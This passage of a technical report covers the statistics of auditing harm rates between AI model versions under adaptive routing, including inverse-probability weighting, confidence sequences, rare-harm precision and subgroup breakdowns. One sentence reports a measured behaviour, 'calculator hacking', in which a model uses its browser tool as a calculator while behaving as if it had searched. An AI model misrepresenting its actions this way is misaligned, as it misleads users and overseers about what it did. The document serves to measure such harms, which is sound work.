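Mixing random choices into a learning algorithm is an old technique. The rule from the first section, known as epsilon-greedy, picks at random with a small fixed probability and otherwise takes the option with the best average so far. In MAD's terms, it combines a constant δ with a router that always picks that best option, so every option has a floor on its probability of being chosen.

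Clipping is more similar to MAD because it can also be added to other algorithms. It raises any probability below a chosen minimum to that minimum and reduces the others to compensate. Liang and Bojinov note that MAD with a constant δ has a similar effect. With two versions and a deterministic router, a 5% minimum and a 10% random share give identical probabilities. The probabilities can differ with Thompson sampling. If the algorithm would give B a 30% chance, clipping leaves it at 30%, whereas MAD moves it towards an even split, to 5% + 27% = 32%.

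*Design-Based Confidence Sequences for Anytime-valid Causal Inference* (Ham, Bojinov and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson for the weighted estimator and applies it to adaptive experiments in which every probability is positive. Two of its four authors worked at Netflix, and one of its examples is a Netflix test in Italy. About 125,000 visitors, assigned by Thompson sampling, saw either the usual sign-up page or one stating that the company accepted a popular prepaid card. The weighted estimate was a drop of 0.33 percentage points in sign-ups, which was not statistically significant. A separate test with fixed probabilities and more than 100,000 visitors also found no significant effect. This agreement is only a modest check on the method because both results were null, although the adaptive test could rule out a gain of two percentage points or more by about the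 100,000th visitor.

Ham, Lindon and colleagues give advice very close to MAD in the online appendix to the journal version of that work, *Design-Based Confidence Sequences*. They warn that algorithms such as Thompson sampling can push probabilities towards zero or one over time, and recommend mixing the adaptive policy with a uniform one, given weight epsilon, to keep the probabilities away from those extremes.

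A fixed epsilon sends the same fraction of users to a random version throughout the experiment. Liang and Bojinov instead let this fraction shrink towards zero, and proved that if it shrinks slowly enough, the auditor still gets valid intervals that narrow around the true difference. Molitor and Gold (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments*, have since extended the design, for instance by using data about each participant to reduce the variance, and released it as an open-source Python package.

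## How fast the random share may shrink when the audit is watched continuously

An auditor needs a margin of error to act on an unbiased estimate, and the right margin depends on how often the auditor looks at the results. An auditor who looks once, after a fixed number of requests, can use a fairly narrow interval, but one who watches a dashboard and stops once B looks clearly worse than A needs a wider one. Liang and Bojinov proved that such a wider interval is valid under the Mixture Adaptive Design, but their proof requires that the random share not shrink too fast.

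### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose A and B are equally harmful, and the auditor raises an alarm whenever the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. One look gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With normally distributed data, ten evenly spaced looks give at least one false alarm about 19% of the time, and a hundred looks about 37%. With no limit on the number of looks, a false alarm is certain, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the running average will repeatedly differ from the true value by more than any fixed number of standard errors as data accumulate.

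In *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021) simulated continuous monitoring with ordinary 90% confidence intervals. The chance that the interval had missed the true effect at least once started at 10% and grew quickly as data came in.

The problem also affects auditors who never look at a dashboard. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an analyst who finds an interval inconclusive and collects more data. The final sample size then depends on the earlier results, so the ordinary interval is no longer valid.

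### Exact and asymptotic confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C_1, C_2, … that satisfies

P(for every t, the true value at time t lies in C_t) ≥ 1 − α.

With a 95% confidence sequence, at least 95% of audits never produce a wrong interval, so the auditor can stop at any time and for any reason. An ordinary interval satisfies a weaker condition, in which the probability of containing the true value is at least 1 − α for each t separately. In an audit of two versions, the true value at time t is the running difference, the average of Y_i(B) − Y_i(A) over the first t requests.

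This freedom makes the intervals wider. The usual interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The kind of sequence that Liang and Bojinov use extends about 3.04 at the sample size the auditor tunes it for, and more at other sizes.

The definition above describes an exact sequence, whose guarantee holds at every sample size. Exact sequences usually require knowing something in advance, such as a bound on the largest possible observation. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues introduced asymptotic confidence sequences to avoid this requirement. A sequence with half-widths V̂_t is asymptotic if there is an exact sequence, usually unknown, with the same centres but half-widths V*_t, and the ratio V*_t/V̂_t tends to 1 with probability 1. Ordinary intervals based on the central limit theorem use a similar approximation.

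*Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) defines the guarantee in a way closer to practice. The auditor waits for m requests before the first look and uses intervals built for that m. As m grows without limit, the chance that any interval from the first look onward misses the true value settles at α or below.

### The interval for the Mixture Adaptive Design

Let D̂_t be the IPW estimate of the running difference after t requests. The auditor also needs a measure of spread,

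Ŝ_t = Σ Y_i² / p_i²,

where p_i is the logged probability of the version that replied. Each harmful reply thus adds the square of its weight. The half-width of the interval is

V̂_t = √[ (2(Ŝ_t η² + 1) / (t² η²)) · log( √(Ŝ_t η² + 1) / α ) ].

The constant η, fixed in advance, determines the sample size at which the interval is tightest relative to an ordinary one.

Liang and Bojinov's Theorem 1 assumes that outcomes are bounded, as harm marks of 0 and 1 always are, and that the total variance of the weighted terms grows at least in proportion to t. Under these assumptions, if δ_t shrinks more slowly than t^−1/4, then D̂_t ± V̂_t is an asymptotic confidence sequence for the running difference, and V̂_t shrinks to zero.

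Liang and Bojinov consider the variance assumption mild. It would fail, for example, if every outcome were zero from some point on. In a harm audit, it holds if the version the router avoids would reply harmfully to a steady fraction of requests. It can fail if that version is harmless, because only the favoured version then replies harmfully, and the router assigns those requests less and less randomly.

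In the original setting, the bandit learns from the same outcome that the experimenter measures. The theorem still holds when the router learns from satisfaction and the auditor measures harm, because the proof requires only that the provider set the routing probabilities before each draw. The theorem can also cover B's harm rate alone if the auditor counts every outcome of A as zero.

In the running example, with δ_t = t^−0.24 and a router that always picks A, Ŝ_t averages about 446,000 after a million requests. On average, an ordinary interval would then be centered on the true difference of 0.8 percentage points and extend about 0.13 points either side. The confidence sequence, tuned for a million requests, extends 0.21 points either side.

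Theorem 2 implies that if the running difference settles at a nonzero value, the interval will exclude zero after a finite number of requests, with probability 1, and the audit can then stop. Both theorems extend to batches and to any pair among several versions. Liang and Bojinov suggest comparing each version with a reference version and dropping the unpromising ones along the way. The 95% guarantee applies to each comparison separately, so with nine comparisons the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 45%. Setting α to 0.05/9 for each comparison would lower that maximum to 5%.

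### Where the limit of 1/4 comes from

The proof applies a theorem by Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues for data in which each step can depend on the past. For the proof to cover a schedule δ_t = t^−a, the exponent a must be small enough to satisfy the theorem's conditions.

One condition is that no single term dominates the total. The squared error of term t is at most a constant times 1/δ_t², or t^(2a), while the total variance grows at least in proportion to t. Single terms therefore become negligible if a is below 1/2. A similar bound shows that the interval's width also shrinks to zero if a is below 1/2.

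The stricter limit comes from estimating the variance. The true variance of a term involves both versions' replies to the same request, and the auditor sees only one. Liang and Bojinov therefore use an upper bound,

σ_i² = Y_i(A)²/p_i(A) + Y_i(B)²/p_i(B),

and estimate it with σ̂_i² = Y_i²/p_i², the quantity summed in Ŝ_t. The estimate is right on average, so the errors X_i = σ̂_i² − σ_i² have mean zero given the past. By a law of large numbers, their average tends to zero if the sum of E[X_i²]/i² is finite.

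To bound E[X_i²], Liang and Bojinov take the largest value that σ̂_i² could have and square it. This gives a constant times 1/δ_i⁴. With δ_i = i^−a, the sum behaves like

Σ i^(4a) / i² = Σ i^(4a−2),

which is finite only if 4a − 2 < −1, or a < 1/4. No other step needs this limit.

The argument has a small gap because the proof as written covers power schedules such as t^−0.24 but not every schedule in the theorem. The theorem allows any share that shrinks more slowly than t^−1/4, including δ_t = (log t / t)^(1/4). For that schedule the terms of the sum are 1/(i log i), so the sum is infinite.

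### A looser limit from the same argument

Larger weights occur less often, but the bound 1/δ_i⁴ is calculated as if the largest weight occurred on every request. At the millionth request of the running example, a reply from B has a weight of 55, and 55⁴ is about 9 million. B gets the request only 1.8% of the time, so the average contribution is about 167,000, or 55³.

Taking the expectation before applying the bound gives, for harm marks,

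E[(σ̂_i²)² | past] = Y_i(A)⁴/p_i(A)³ + Y_i(B)⁴/p_i(B)³ ≤ 16/δ_i³.

One factor of p cancels because it is the probability of seeing that reply. The sum then behaves like Σ i^(3a−2), which is finite for any a below 1/3. The other steps allow exponents up to 1/2, so Theorem 1 holds under its original assumptions for every exponent below 1/3. This also closes the gap for schedules such as (log t / t)^(1/4). This derivation extends the published proof, which stops at 1/4.

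Even 1/3 is not a fundamental limit. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues require only that the ratio of estimated to true variance tend to 1, so the error in Ŝ_t need only become small relative to its target, S_t = Σ σ_i². The large weights that make Ŝ_t noisy can also make S_t grow faster than t. The relative error tends to zero if the sum of E[X_i²]/S_i² is finite.

For harm marks, E[X_i²] is at most 4σ_i²/δ_i². Since S_i grows at least like i, the sum is at most a constant times Σ σ_i²/S_i^(2−2a). Each σ_i² equals S_i − S_{i−1}, so this sum is no larger than an integral of s^(2a−2), which is finite when a is below 1/2. The condition on single terms also holds only up to a = 1/2.

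| Guarantee | Exponent a in δ_t = t^−a |
|---|---|
| The estimate is unbiased | Any, since the share stays above zero |
| The variance of the estimate tends to zero | Below 1 |
| Confidence sequence, published proof | Below 1/4 |
| Confidence sequence, expectation taken first | Below 1/3 |
| Confidence sequence, error compared with total variance | Below 1/2 |

The variance is at most a constant times t^(a−1), which shrinks toward zero only if a is below 1. At a = 1, B would receive only about seven forced requests in the first million, so its harm rate would remain almost unknown.

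Over a million requests, a random share of t^−0.24 forces about 47,800 user requests to be routed at random, while t^−0.33 forces about 15,600. The published condition excludes t^(−1/3), the rate that balances loss to users against audit error in one standard calculation, but the looser limit allows it.

A valid exponent can still be a poor choice. If the random share shrinks as t^−0.49, B would get about 1,100 forced requests in a million, and about 11 of its replies would be harmful. The variance estimate would then rest on too few events for a large-sample guarantee to be of much use.

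### Coverage and width in simulations

Liang and Bojinov tested the design on two options with success rates of 50% and 50%, 60% and 80%, or 20% and 80%, so the true difference was 0, 0.2 or 0.6. They ran each experiment for 10,000 steps, with Thompson sampling as the bandit algorithm, and repeated it 100 times. They compared a random share of t^−0.24, the same share with a minimum of 20%, a fifty-fifty design and an unmodified bandit.

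Both versions of the Mixture Adaptive Design kept at least 95% coverage, even early on. The unmodified bandit did so only when the options were equal, because it kept using both only in that case. When the options differed, its intervals were wider than those of the Mixture Adaptive Design and still missed the true value too often. In many of its runs, the interval never excluded zero.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because "coverage" here means the share of looks so far at which the interval contained the truth. A 95% confidence sequence guarantees that, in 95% of audits, the interval contains the truth at every look. If 10% of audits had misses, each at a fifth of its looks, average coverage would be 98%, but the false-alarm rate would be twice the allowed 5%. A hundred runs are also too few to estimate a small error rate precisely; if five of them had contained a miss,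 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 11%.

Liang and Bojinov report that the mixed design's intervals were nearly as narrow as the fifty-fifty design's. Their formula implies the following half-widths after 10,000 steps, assuming the bandit always picks the better option.

| True difference | Fifty-fifty | Share of at least 20% | Share of t^−0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
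| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

When the difference is 0.2 and the random share shrinks as t^−0.24, the interval is about twice as wide as under the fifty-fifty design. "Nearly as narrow" is a fair description relative to the unmodified bandit, but otherwise it overstates how narrow the interval is.

A related test with a UCB algorithm measured how much later the mixed design reached a conclusion than the fifty-fifty design. The experimenter stopped as soon as the interval excluded zero. With success rates of 20% and 80%, the median delay was zero and the longest was 88 steps. With rates of 20% and 30%, the median was 275 steps and the longest was 3,895.

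### When the difference shrinks or changes sign

In two further tests, the true difference was 0.6 for the first 500 steps, then changed to 0.2 in one test and −0.1 in the other. Liang and Bojinov used UCB with a share of t^−0.24 and again ran 10,000 steps 100 times. The intervals followed the running difference through both changes, though this took a rather large number of observations.

However, the running difference can lag far behind the current one. In the sign-change test, the current difference is −0.1 from step 501 onward, but the running difference is still +0.25 at step 1,000 and reaches zero only at step 3,500.

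The same could happen in a harm audit if a change in traffic made A the more harmful version. Liang and Bojinov warn that under drift, an interval that excludes zero may not indicate a lasting difference. They advise managers to check whether the estimate is stabilizing before stopping because the interval excludes zero.

### Exact sequences

An auditor who wants a guarantee at every sample size can use an exact confidence sequence instead of an asymptotic one. Liang and Bojinov considered one that Howard and colleagues published in 2021. It requires a known, fixed floor, so with a UCB router the random share could not shrink to zero. In simulations with such a floor, its intervals were much wider than the asymptotic ones and excluded zero much later.

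Ham, Lindon and colleagues derive an exact confidence sequence with a simple formula, but its width doesn't shrink to zero. In their example, a message alert has a constant effect of −0.1. The analyst can stop after 210 observations, but the interval is still wide after 10,000.

Suppose the service in the running example keeps a constant random share of 10% and the router always picks A. The two formulas then give these approximate half-widths, in percentage points, for the difference in harm rates.

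| Requests | Exact sequence | Asymptotic sequence, tuned for a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.6 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

After a million requests the exact guarantee costs little extra width, although this sequence could never get below about 0.025 points.

Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues construct exact sequences that don't need a fixed floor. The largest possible weight can be unknown or even infinite, as long as each individual weight is finite. Pure UCB doesn't meet this condition, but adding any positive random share is enough to meet it. Their intervals depend mainly on the weights that actually occur. In their example, most patients have a one-in-five chance of getting a new treatment, and a small high-risk group has a one-in-a-thousand chance. A worst-case method would have to allow for a weight of 1,000 for every patient, although most weights are 5.

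The assumptions allow requests to drift over time, but not to depend on earlier routing. The intervals shrink at their fastest rate only if the variance of the weighted outcomes is also stable. That variance grows as the random share approaches zero, so the intervals would narrow more slowly.

### What the asymptotic guarantee leaves open

An asymptotic guarantee doesn't limit the error rate at any given sample size. After 50,000 requests, the interval might be close to that of the underlying exact sequence or much too narrow, and auditors can't tell which from the theorem. The risk is greatest for rare harms, where the variance estimate depends on a few replies.

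Liang and Bojinov address this concern with Theorem 3. If the running difference settles at a nonzero value, the underlying exact sequence will also exclude zero after a finite number of requests. An auditor who could see the exact sequence would therefore reach the same conclusion, but later.

This reply is weaker than it sounds because the theorem assumes that the long-run difference is not zero, so it doesn't cover the case in which the versions are equally harmful and the alarm is false. The theorem also doesn't limit how much later the exact sequence would reach its conclusion. Liang and Bojinov have a better, practical defence. They point to their simulations and to the long use of large-sample tests in statistics, and they recommend collecting more observations after the interval first excludes zero to see whether it still does. An auditor can also set the date of the first look in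 advance and ignore everything before it.

Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues treat the choice between a stronger guarantee and a narrower interval as a matter of philosophical preference. In a harm audit, the choice might also depend on the consequences. An asymptotic sequence seems adequate for deciding which version to investigate next, but a regulator planning to impose a penalty has more reason to want an exact one.

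### Later work on the rate

No published extension of the design appears to have relaxed the 1/4 limit. Molitor and Gold keep the original condition. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference*, instead address cases where one person's treatment can affect another's outcome. They build an asymptotic confidence sequence for these cases and work out the trade-off between regret and accuracy, which they say Liang and Bojinov had not analysed rigorously.

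Some questions can be answered with less randomisation. *Demonstration Experiments* (2026) analyses tests of whether results cross a threshold, and finds that this is much easier to test than which option is best. Threshold tests can reach sharp conclusions even when adaptive sampling is almost unrestricted. This might help an auditor who only needs to know whether harm exceeds a legal limit, but estimating the difference between A and B still requires data on both.

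Analyzing the audit only once, at the end, also allows more freedom in how the random share shrinks. *Valid Post-Contextual Bandit Inference* (2025) describes an estimator by Bibaut and colleagues that divides each term by an estimate of its standard deviation, which stops the largest weights from dominating. The estimator's distribution approaches a normal distribution even when exploration decays, so an ordinary confidence interval works at a sample size chosen in advance.

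An audit watched continuously until a known end date falls between one checked once and one watched indefinitely. Mathis and Waudby-Smith construct intervals for this case. For an audit watched from its 100,000th request to its millionth, the half-width is about 2.85 standard errors throughout, by a standard approximation. A confidence sequence valid indefinitely and tuned for the end date would need about 3.9 standard errors at the start of that period and 3.04 at the end. Their theory allows each observation to depend on earlier ones, but their worked example adapts its probabilities to gain precision, whereas a router adapts them to favour the better version.

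## How precise an audit a given random share can support

The width of the interval for B's harm rate depends mainly on how many requests B answers. The auditor's worst case is a router that always picks A, because B then receives only forced requests. If the router sometimes picks B, B's routing probability rises above the floor and the estimate becomes more precise.

### The variance of B's estimated harm rate

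With two versions and a router that always picks A, request t goes to B with probability p_t = δ_t/2. The variance of B's term in the IPW sum is then Y_t(B) · (1 − p_t)/p_t, which is close to Y_t(B)/p_t when p_t is small. *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (2024) describes the same scaling, in which a term's variance is inversely proportional to the assignment probability, as a general property of IPW estimators.

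The system makes each draw separately, so the variances add. If B's harmful replies occur evenly over the traffic at a rate r, the variance of the estimate after T requests is

Var ≈ (r/T²) · Σ 2/δ_t.

For a share δ_t = t^−a, the sum of t^a up to T is about T^(1+a)/(1 + a), which gives

Var ≈ 2r / ((1 + a) · T^(1−a)).

The number of forced requests that B receives is

N_B = Σ δ_t/2 ≈ T^(1−a) / (2(1 − a)).

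Substituting this into the variance gives

Var ≈ r / ((1 − a²) · N_B).

With a constant share, a is zero and the variance is r/N_B. For the same number of forced requests, the variance is about 6% larger if the share falls as t^−0.24 and 12.5% larger if it falls as t^(−1/3). A constant share gives the most precise audit for a given N_B because the variance depends on the average of 1/p, and low probabilities raise that average more than high ones reduce it. Two requests with probabilities of 1% and 9% add 100 + 11 = 111 to the sum of 1/p, while two at 5% add 20 + 20 = 40.

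This penalty applies to plain IPW. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) shows that weights proportional to the routing probability minimise the approximate variance. Under drift, however, such weights can reintroduce bias. Drift also changes the variance of plain IPW. If B's harm rate rises from 0.5% to 1.5% halfway through, the variance under t^−0.24 is about 8% higher than with a constant rate of 1.0%, because more of the harm occurs when the inverse-probability weights are large.

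The content platform Pinterest measures harm with a formula of the same form. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform's daily audit of the fraction of views that go to content breaking a given rule. For rare violations, the paper approximates the half-width of the 95% interval as 1.96 · √(rate / effective sample size), where the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For B's replies under t^−a, the effective sample size is (1 − a²) · N_B, so the two formulas agree. B's 23,900 replies under t^−0.24 give about the same precision as 22,500 equally weighted ones.

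### Four schedules compared

For a million requests and a true harm rate of 1.0%, the formula gives the following half-widths in percentage points. The last column uses Liang and Bojinov's formula, tuned for a million requests, for the difference between B and A.

| Random share | Forced requests to B | Harmful replies among them | 95% interval for B, one look | Confidence sequence for the difference |
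|---|---|---|---|---|
| t^−0.24 | 23,900 | 239 | ±0.13 | ±0.21 |
| t^(−1/3) | 7,500 | 75 | ±0.24 | ±0.37 |
| Constant 5% | 25,000 | 250 | ±0.12 | ±0.20 |
| Constant 1% | 5,000 | 50 | ±0.28 | ±0.43 |

Almost all of the gap between the last two columns comes from continuous monitoring. A answers nearly all the traffic, so random routing leaves its harm rate uncertain by only about 0.001 points under t^−0.24, and the difference between the two models' rates is about as uncertain as B's rate alone. To narrow the confidence sequence from ±0.21 to ±0.13 points, B would need roughly two and a half times as many forced requests, which would take about three times as much traffic because the share keeps shrinking.

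All four schedules are precise enough to show which version is more harmful, since the true difference is 0.8 points and even the widest interval would typically exclude zero. A provider that only needs to know whether B is much worse than A can therefore use a constant 1% share. Measuring B's rate to within an eighth of its value takes a share of about 5%, which exposes more users to the worse version.

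Shares that fall faster than these can make an audit much less precise. The simulations in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) ran for 10,000 steps and included one algorithm whose floor decays towards zero, with an exponent of 1/2. In two environments built to be difficult, the variance of the weighted estimator was one to two orders of magnitude larger with this algorithm than with the others. In two other environments, it was the smallest. In the running example, a share of t^−0.5 would give B only 1,000 requests in a million, and the variance would be 33 times that of a constant 5% share.

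### Choosing a constant share for a target precision

With K versions and a constant share δ, a version at the floor receives δT/K requests. Setting the half-width h equal to z · √(r · K/(δT)) and solving for the share gives

δ = K · r · z² / (T · h²),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval that the auditor checks once.

Suppose the auditor wants to estimate B's harm rate to within 0.1 percentage points, expects it to be about 1%, and has a million requests. Then δ = 2 × 0.01 × 3.84 / (1,000,000 × 0.001²) = 7.7%, and B receives about 38,400 forced requests. The formula slightly overstates the required share because it replaces (1 − p)/p with 1/p. The exact version, δ = K / (1 + T·h²/(r·z²)), gives 7.4%. For a confidence sequence tuned to the end of the audit, z is about 3.04, and the simple formula gives a share of 18%.

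Halving the half-width takes four times the share. The auditor also has to guess r before measuring it, and a low guess leads to a wider interval than planned. If B's rate turned out to be 2%, the half-width would be 0.14 points instead of 0.1. Planning for the highest plausible rate is therefore safer.

The formula covers only the randomness in routing. Dobi and colleagues found that in many policy areas, inconsistent judgements and changes in the mix of topics moved the daily figures more than sampling error did. They write that a larger sample alone doesn't make the measurement more convincing when the judgements are the weak point.

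### Rare harms

One in a hundred is a high rate for a serious harm. If B would reply harmfully to one request in 10,000, its 23,900 forced requests under t^−0.24 would produce about 2.4 harmful replies on average, and none in 9% of audits. A single harmful reply near the end would have a weight of 55 and raise the estimate by 0.55 per 10,000, more than half the true rate. The usual interval around the true value would run from −0.3 to 2.3 per 10,000.

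Real misbehaviour can be about this rare. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations, including "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. For GPT-5.4, the OpenAI team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies before looking at the production figures, which showed 35.2. An audit of 25,000 replies would include, on average, about nine cases at the measured rate and fewer than one at the predicted rate.

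Relative precision depends on the number of harmful replies the auditor finds. To estimate a rate to within a fraction c of its value, the auditor needs to find about (1.96/c)² harmful replies, whatever the rate. That is 384 for ±10%, 96 for ±20% and 15 for ±50%. The next table gives the constant share that two versions would need for ±50%, calculated with the exact formula.

| B's harm rate | Share needed with 1 million requests | Share needed with 100 million requests |
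|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| 35.2 in 100,000 | 8.4% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27% | 0.3% |
| 1.7 in 100,000 | 95% | 1.8% |

A small service would have to route much of its traffic at random to measure such harms, whereas a fraction of a percent can be enough for a very large one. For a harm that occurs in one in 10,000 replies, though, the auditor has to judge more than 130,000 of B's replies whatever the size of the service. Pinterest uses a language model to judge volumes like this and selects items partly by a risk score, which raised the proportion of violations in its samples by a factor of 6 to 11. An auditor could also use risk scores to choose which of B's replies to check, but they can't make up for having too few replies from B.

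Judging errors also matter more when harm is rare. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 and only one reply in 10,000 is harmful, there will be about ten false alarms for every real case. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction, (measured rate − f)/(s − f), where f is the proportion of harmless items the judge flags and s is the proportion of harmful items it catches. In this example, the correction is useful only if f is known to well within 0.01 percentage points.

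### When the audit finds no harm

If none of B's forced replies is harmful, the estimated rate and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the usual interval shrinks to a single point, as if B were certainly harmless. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticise language model evaluations for relying on such intervals. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which keeps a positive width even when there are no failures. Rare harms are a harder case than their simulations, which drew the true rate uniformly from 0 to 100%. For a true rate of one in 10,000 under t^−0.24, the usual interval would shrink to zero in 9% of audits and so could not reach 95% coverage.

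Both recommended intervals weight every observation equally, so they suit the forced replies from a constant share but would need adapting for a share that shrinks.

The auditor can still report an upper limit. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that 100,000 sampled replies have a 95% chance of including at least one failure if the true rate is about 0.003%. By the same arithmetic, 25,000 replies from B with no failures would let the auditor rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate above about 0.012%, or three divided by the number of replies. Meta also reports an upper limit when violations are so rare that its sample of Facebook and Instagram views contains too few of them. *Prevalence*, which explains the company's sampling, gives the example of a 0.04% limit for terrorist propaganda. An upper limit may be all a regulator needs,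 but it can't show which of two versions is safer when both are below it.

Williams and colleagues compare rates by dividing one by another, so they sometimes need a number other than zero. They add half a case to the count and one to the sample size. For 25,000 replies with no observed harm, this gives a rate of 2 in 100,000, which comes entirely from the adjustment.

When there are too few forced requests, an auditor with access to a model's internals can study the harm directly on selected prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activations so that it produced harmful replies more often, then weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With about 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.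 These are probabilities of a harmful reply to one given prompt, so the auditor would still need to know how often users send prompts like it.

### Requests that add no variance

Rare harm also weakens the confidence sequence. When neither version would reply harmfully to a request, that request's term is zero whichever version receives it, so the random draw adds no design-based variance. This holds for at least 98.8% of requests in the running example.

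Liang and Bojinov's theorem describes what happens after B has answered many requests on which it causes harm, and an audit of a rare harm may end before then. If B's harm rate is steady at one in 10,000, the theorem's assumption that the total variance grows at least in proportion to the number of requests still holds, because any positive constant of proportionality will do. But in an audit of B's rate alone, all the variance in a million requests comes from the about 100 on which B would cause harm, and B answers two or three of those.

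Until B gives its first harmful reply, Ŝ_t is zero and the half-width reduces to 2.45/(η·t). It then depends only on the tuning constant η and the number of requests t, so it would be the same if B had never answered a request. If η is tuned for a million requests as Liang and Bojinov recommend, and the true rate is 1 per 10,000, the interval at the end of the audit extends about 9 per 10,000 on either side of the estimate. This interval probably contains the true rate, but it is too wide to be of much use.

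An auditor might tune η to the much smaller variance expected for a rare harm. This would narrow the final interval to about ±2 per 10,000 but make the early intervals unreliable. If B gives no harmful reply in the first 580,000 requests, the interval will by then have narrowed around zero and will exclude the true rate. Under t^−0.24 this happens in about a fifth of audits, although the nominal error rate is 5%.

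Ham and colleagues found in simulations that asymptotic sequences kept their coverage early on, partly because a cautious variance estimate made them wide. That protection is missing here because the variance estimate is zero when there are no harmful replies. Auditors can guard against this by setting the first look in advance for a time when B should have given, say, 30 harmful replies. Under t^−0.24, this takes about 65,000 requests if B's harm rate is 1%, and about 28 million if it is one in 10,000.

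### User groups, request types and ten versions

An average can hide a version's failures with a particular group of users. To check a group separately, the auditor can apply the same weights within it and divide by the number of requests the group sent, which is in the provider's log. Pinterest likewise draws one sample a day and uses it for breakdowns by country, part of the site and age of the content. Each breakdown uses only part of the sample, so the interval for a group that sends a fraction g of the traffic is 1/√g times as wide as the overall interval, if the group has the same harm rate as the traffic overall.

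The table below shows B's results under t^−0.24 after a million requests. It includes an invented language group that sends 1% of the traffic, with the usual mix of ordinary and sensitive requests. The half-widths are in percentage points, and the last column is for a service with ten versions.

| Requests | True harm rate | Replies from B, two versions | Half-width, two versions | Half-width, ten versions |
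|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0% | 23,900 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary | 0.5% | 21,500 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Sensitive | 5.5% | 2,390 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| One language | 1.0% | 239 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Sensitive requests in that language | 5.5% | 24 | 10 | 22 |

The audit measures B's rate of harmful replies to within 18% of its value for sensitive requests and 19% for ordinary ones, even though B answers nine times as many ordinary requests. The relative precision is slightly better for sensitive requests because they produce more harmful replies, about 131 compared with 107. A small, high-risk group can therefore be easier to audit than you would expect from its size.

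The language group has no such advantage, because B gives it only two or three harmful replies in the whole audit. Measuring a 1% harm rate in this group is therefore as hard as measuring a rate of one in 10,000 across all traffic. If B's true rate for these users were 2%, twice the average, the audit would probably not reveal it. The half-widths in the last two rows show only the scale of the uncertainty, since the usual interval is a poor approximation with so few harmful replies.

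In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), the confidence intervals for one model's balanced accuracy spanned 21.1 percentage points for white patients and between 66.6 and 100 points for the other groups. An interval of 100 points covers every possible value. The model appeared to perform better for white patients, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish whether it did.

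Checking many groups also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 separate groups and a 95% interval for each, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is about 64%. For all 20 intervals to contain their true rates with 95% probability, each would have to be about 50% wider.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, address the shortage of data in small groups with a statistical model that uses results from other groups to stabilize each estimate. This can narrow the intervals, but it relies on the model's assumptions about how the groups are related. For example, a language in which B is unusually harmful might look closer to average than it is.

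Adding versions divides the random share further. With ten versions, each gets a tenth of the forced requests instead of half, so a version that the router avoids receives about 4,800 of a million requests under a random share of t^−0.24. Its interval is √5, or about 2.2, times as wide as with two versions. Restoring the original precision would take a random share five times as large, so a constant 5% share would have to rise to 25%. If the version gives a harmful reply to one request in 10,000, the expected number of harmful replies in the audit is about 0.5.

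The auditor may also need to compare two rarely used versions with each other, instead of comparing one of them with A. Comparing one with A is almost as precise as estimating that version's harm rate alone, because A's rate is so well known, but the difference between two rarely used versions combines the uncertainty of both. If each has a harm rate of about 1%, the interval for their difference is about ±0.41 points, so the audit could easily miss a difference of 0.3 points. Molitor and Gold identify this lack of data on less favoured options as a weakness of the original design, and propose moving some traffic towards those options.

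## What the random share costs users and how to choose it

Random routing sends some users to a worse version than the router would have chosen. Liang and Bojinov give a simple formula for the loss. Under the Mixture Adaptive Design, a request gets the average result of all versions with probability δ_t and the router's expected result otherwise. Subtracting this mixture from the router's expected result gives

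added cost at request t = δ_t · (router's expected result − average result of all versions).

The same formula works for any outcome, so a provider can calculate the cost once in satisfaction and again in harm.

### Two measures of cost in the running example

The router always picks A, which satisfies 80% of users, while the two versions average 77%. Each forced request therefore adds 0.03 dissatisfied users on average. A's replies are harmful 0.2% of the time, and the two versions average 0.6%, so each forced request also adds an average of 0.004 harmful replies. Over a million requests, the totals are as follows.

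| Random share | Forced requests | More dissatisfied users | More harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| t^−0.24 | 47,800 | 1,430 | 190 |
| t^(−1/3) | 15,000 | 450 | 60 |
| Constant 5% | 50,000 | 1,500 | 200 |
| Constant 1% | 10,000 | 300 | 40 |

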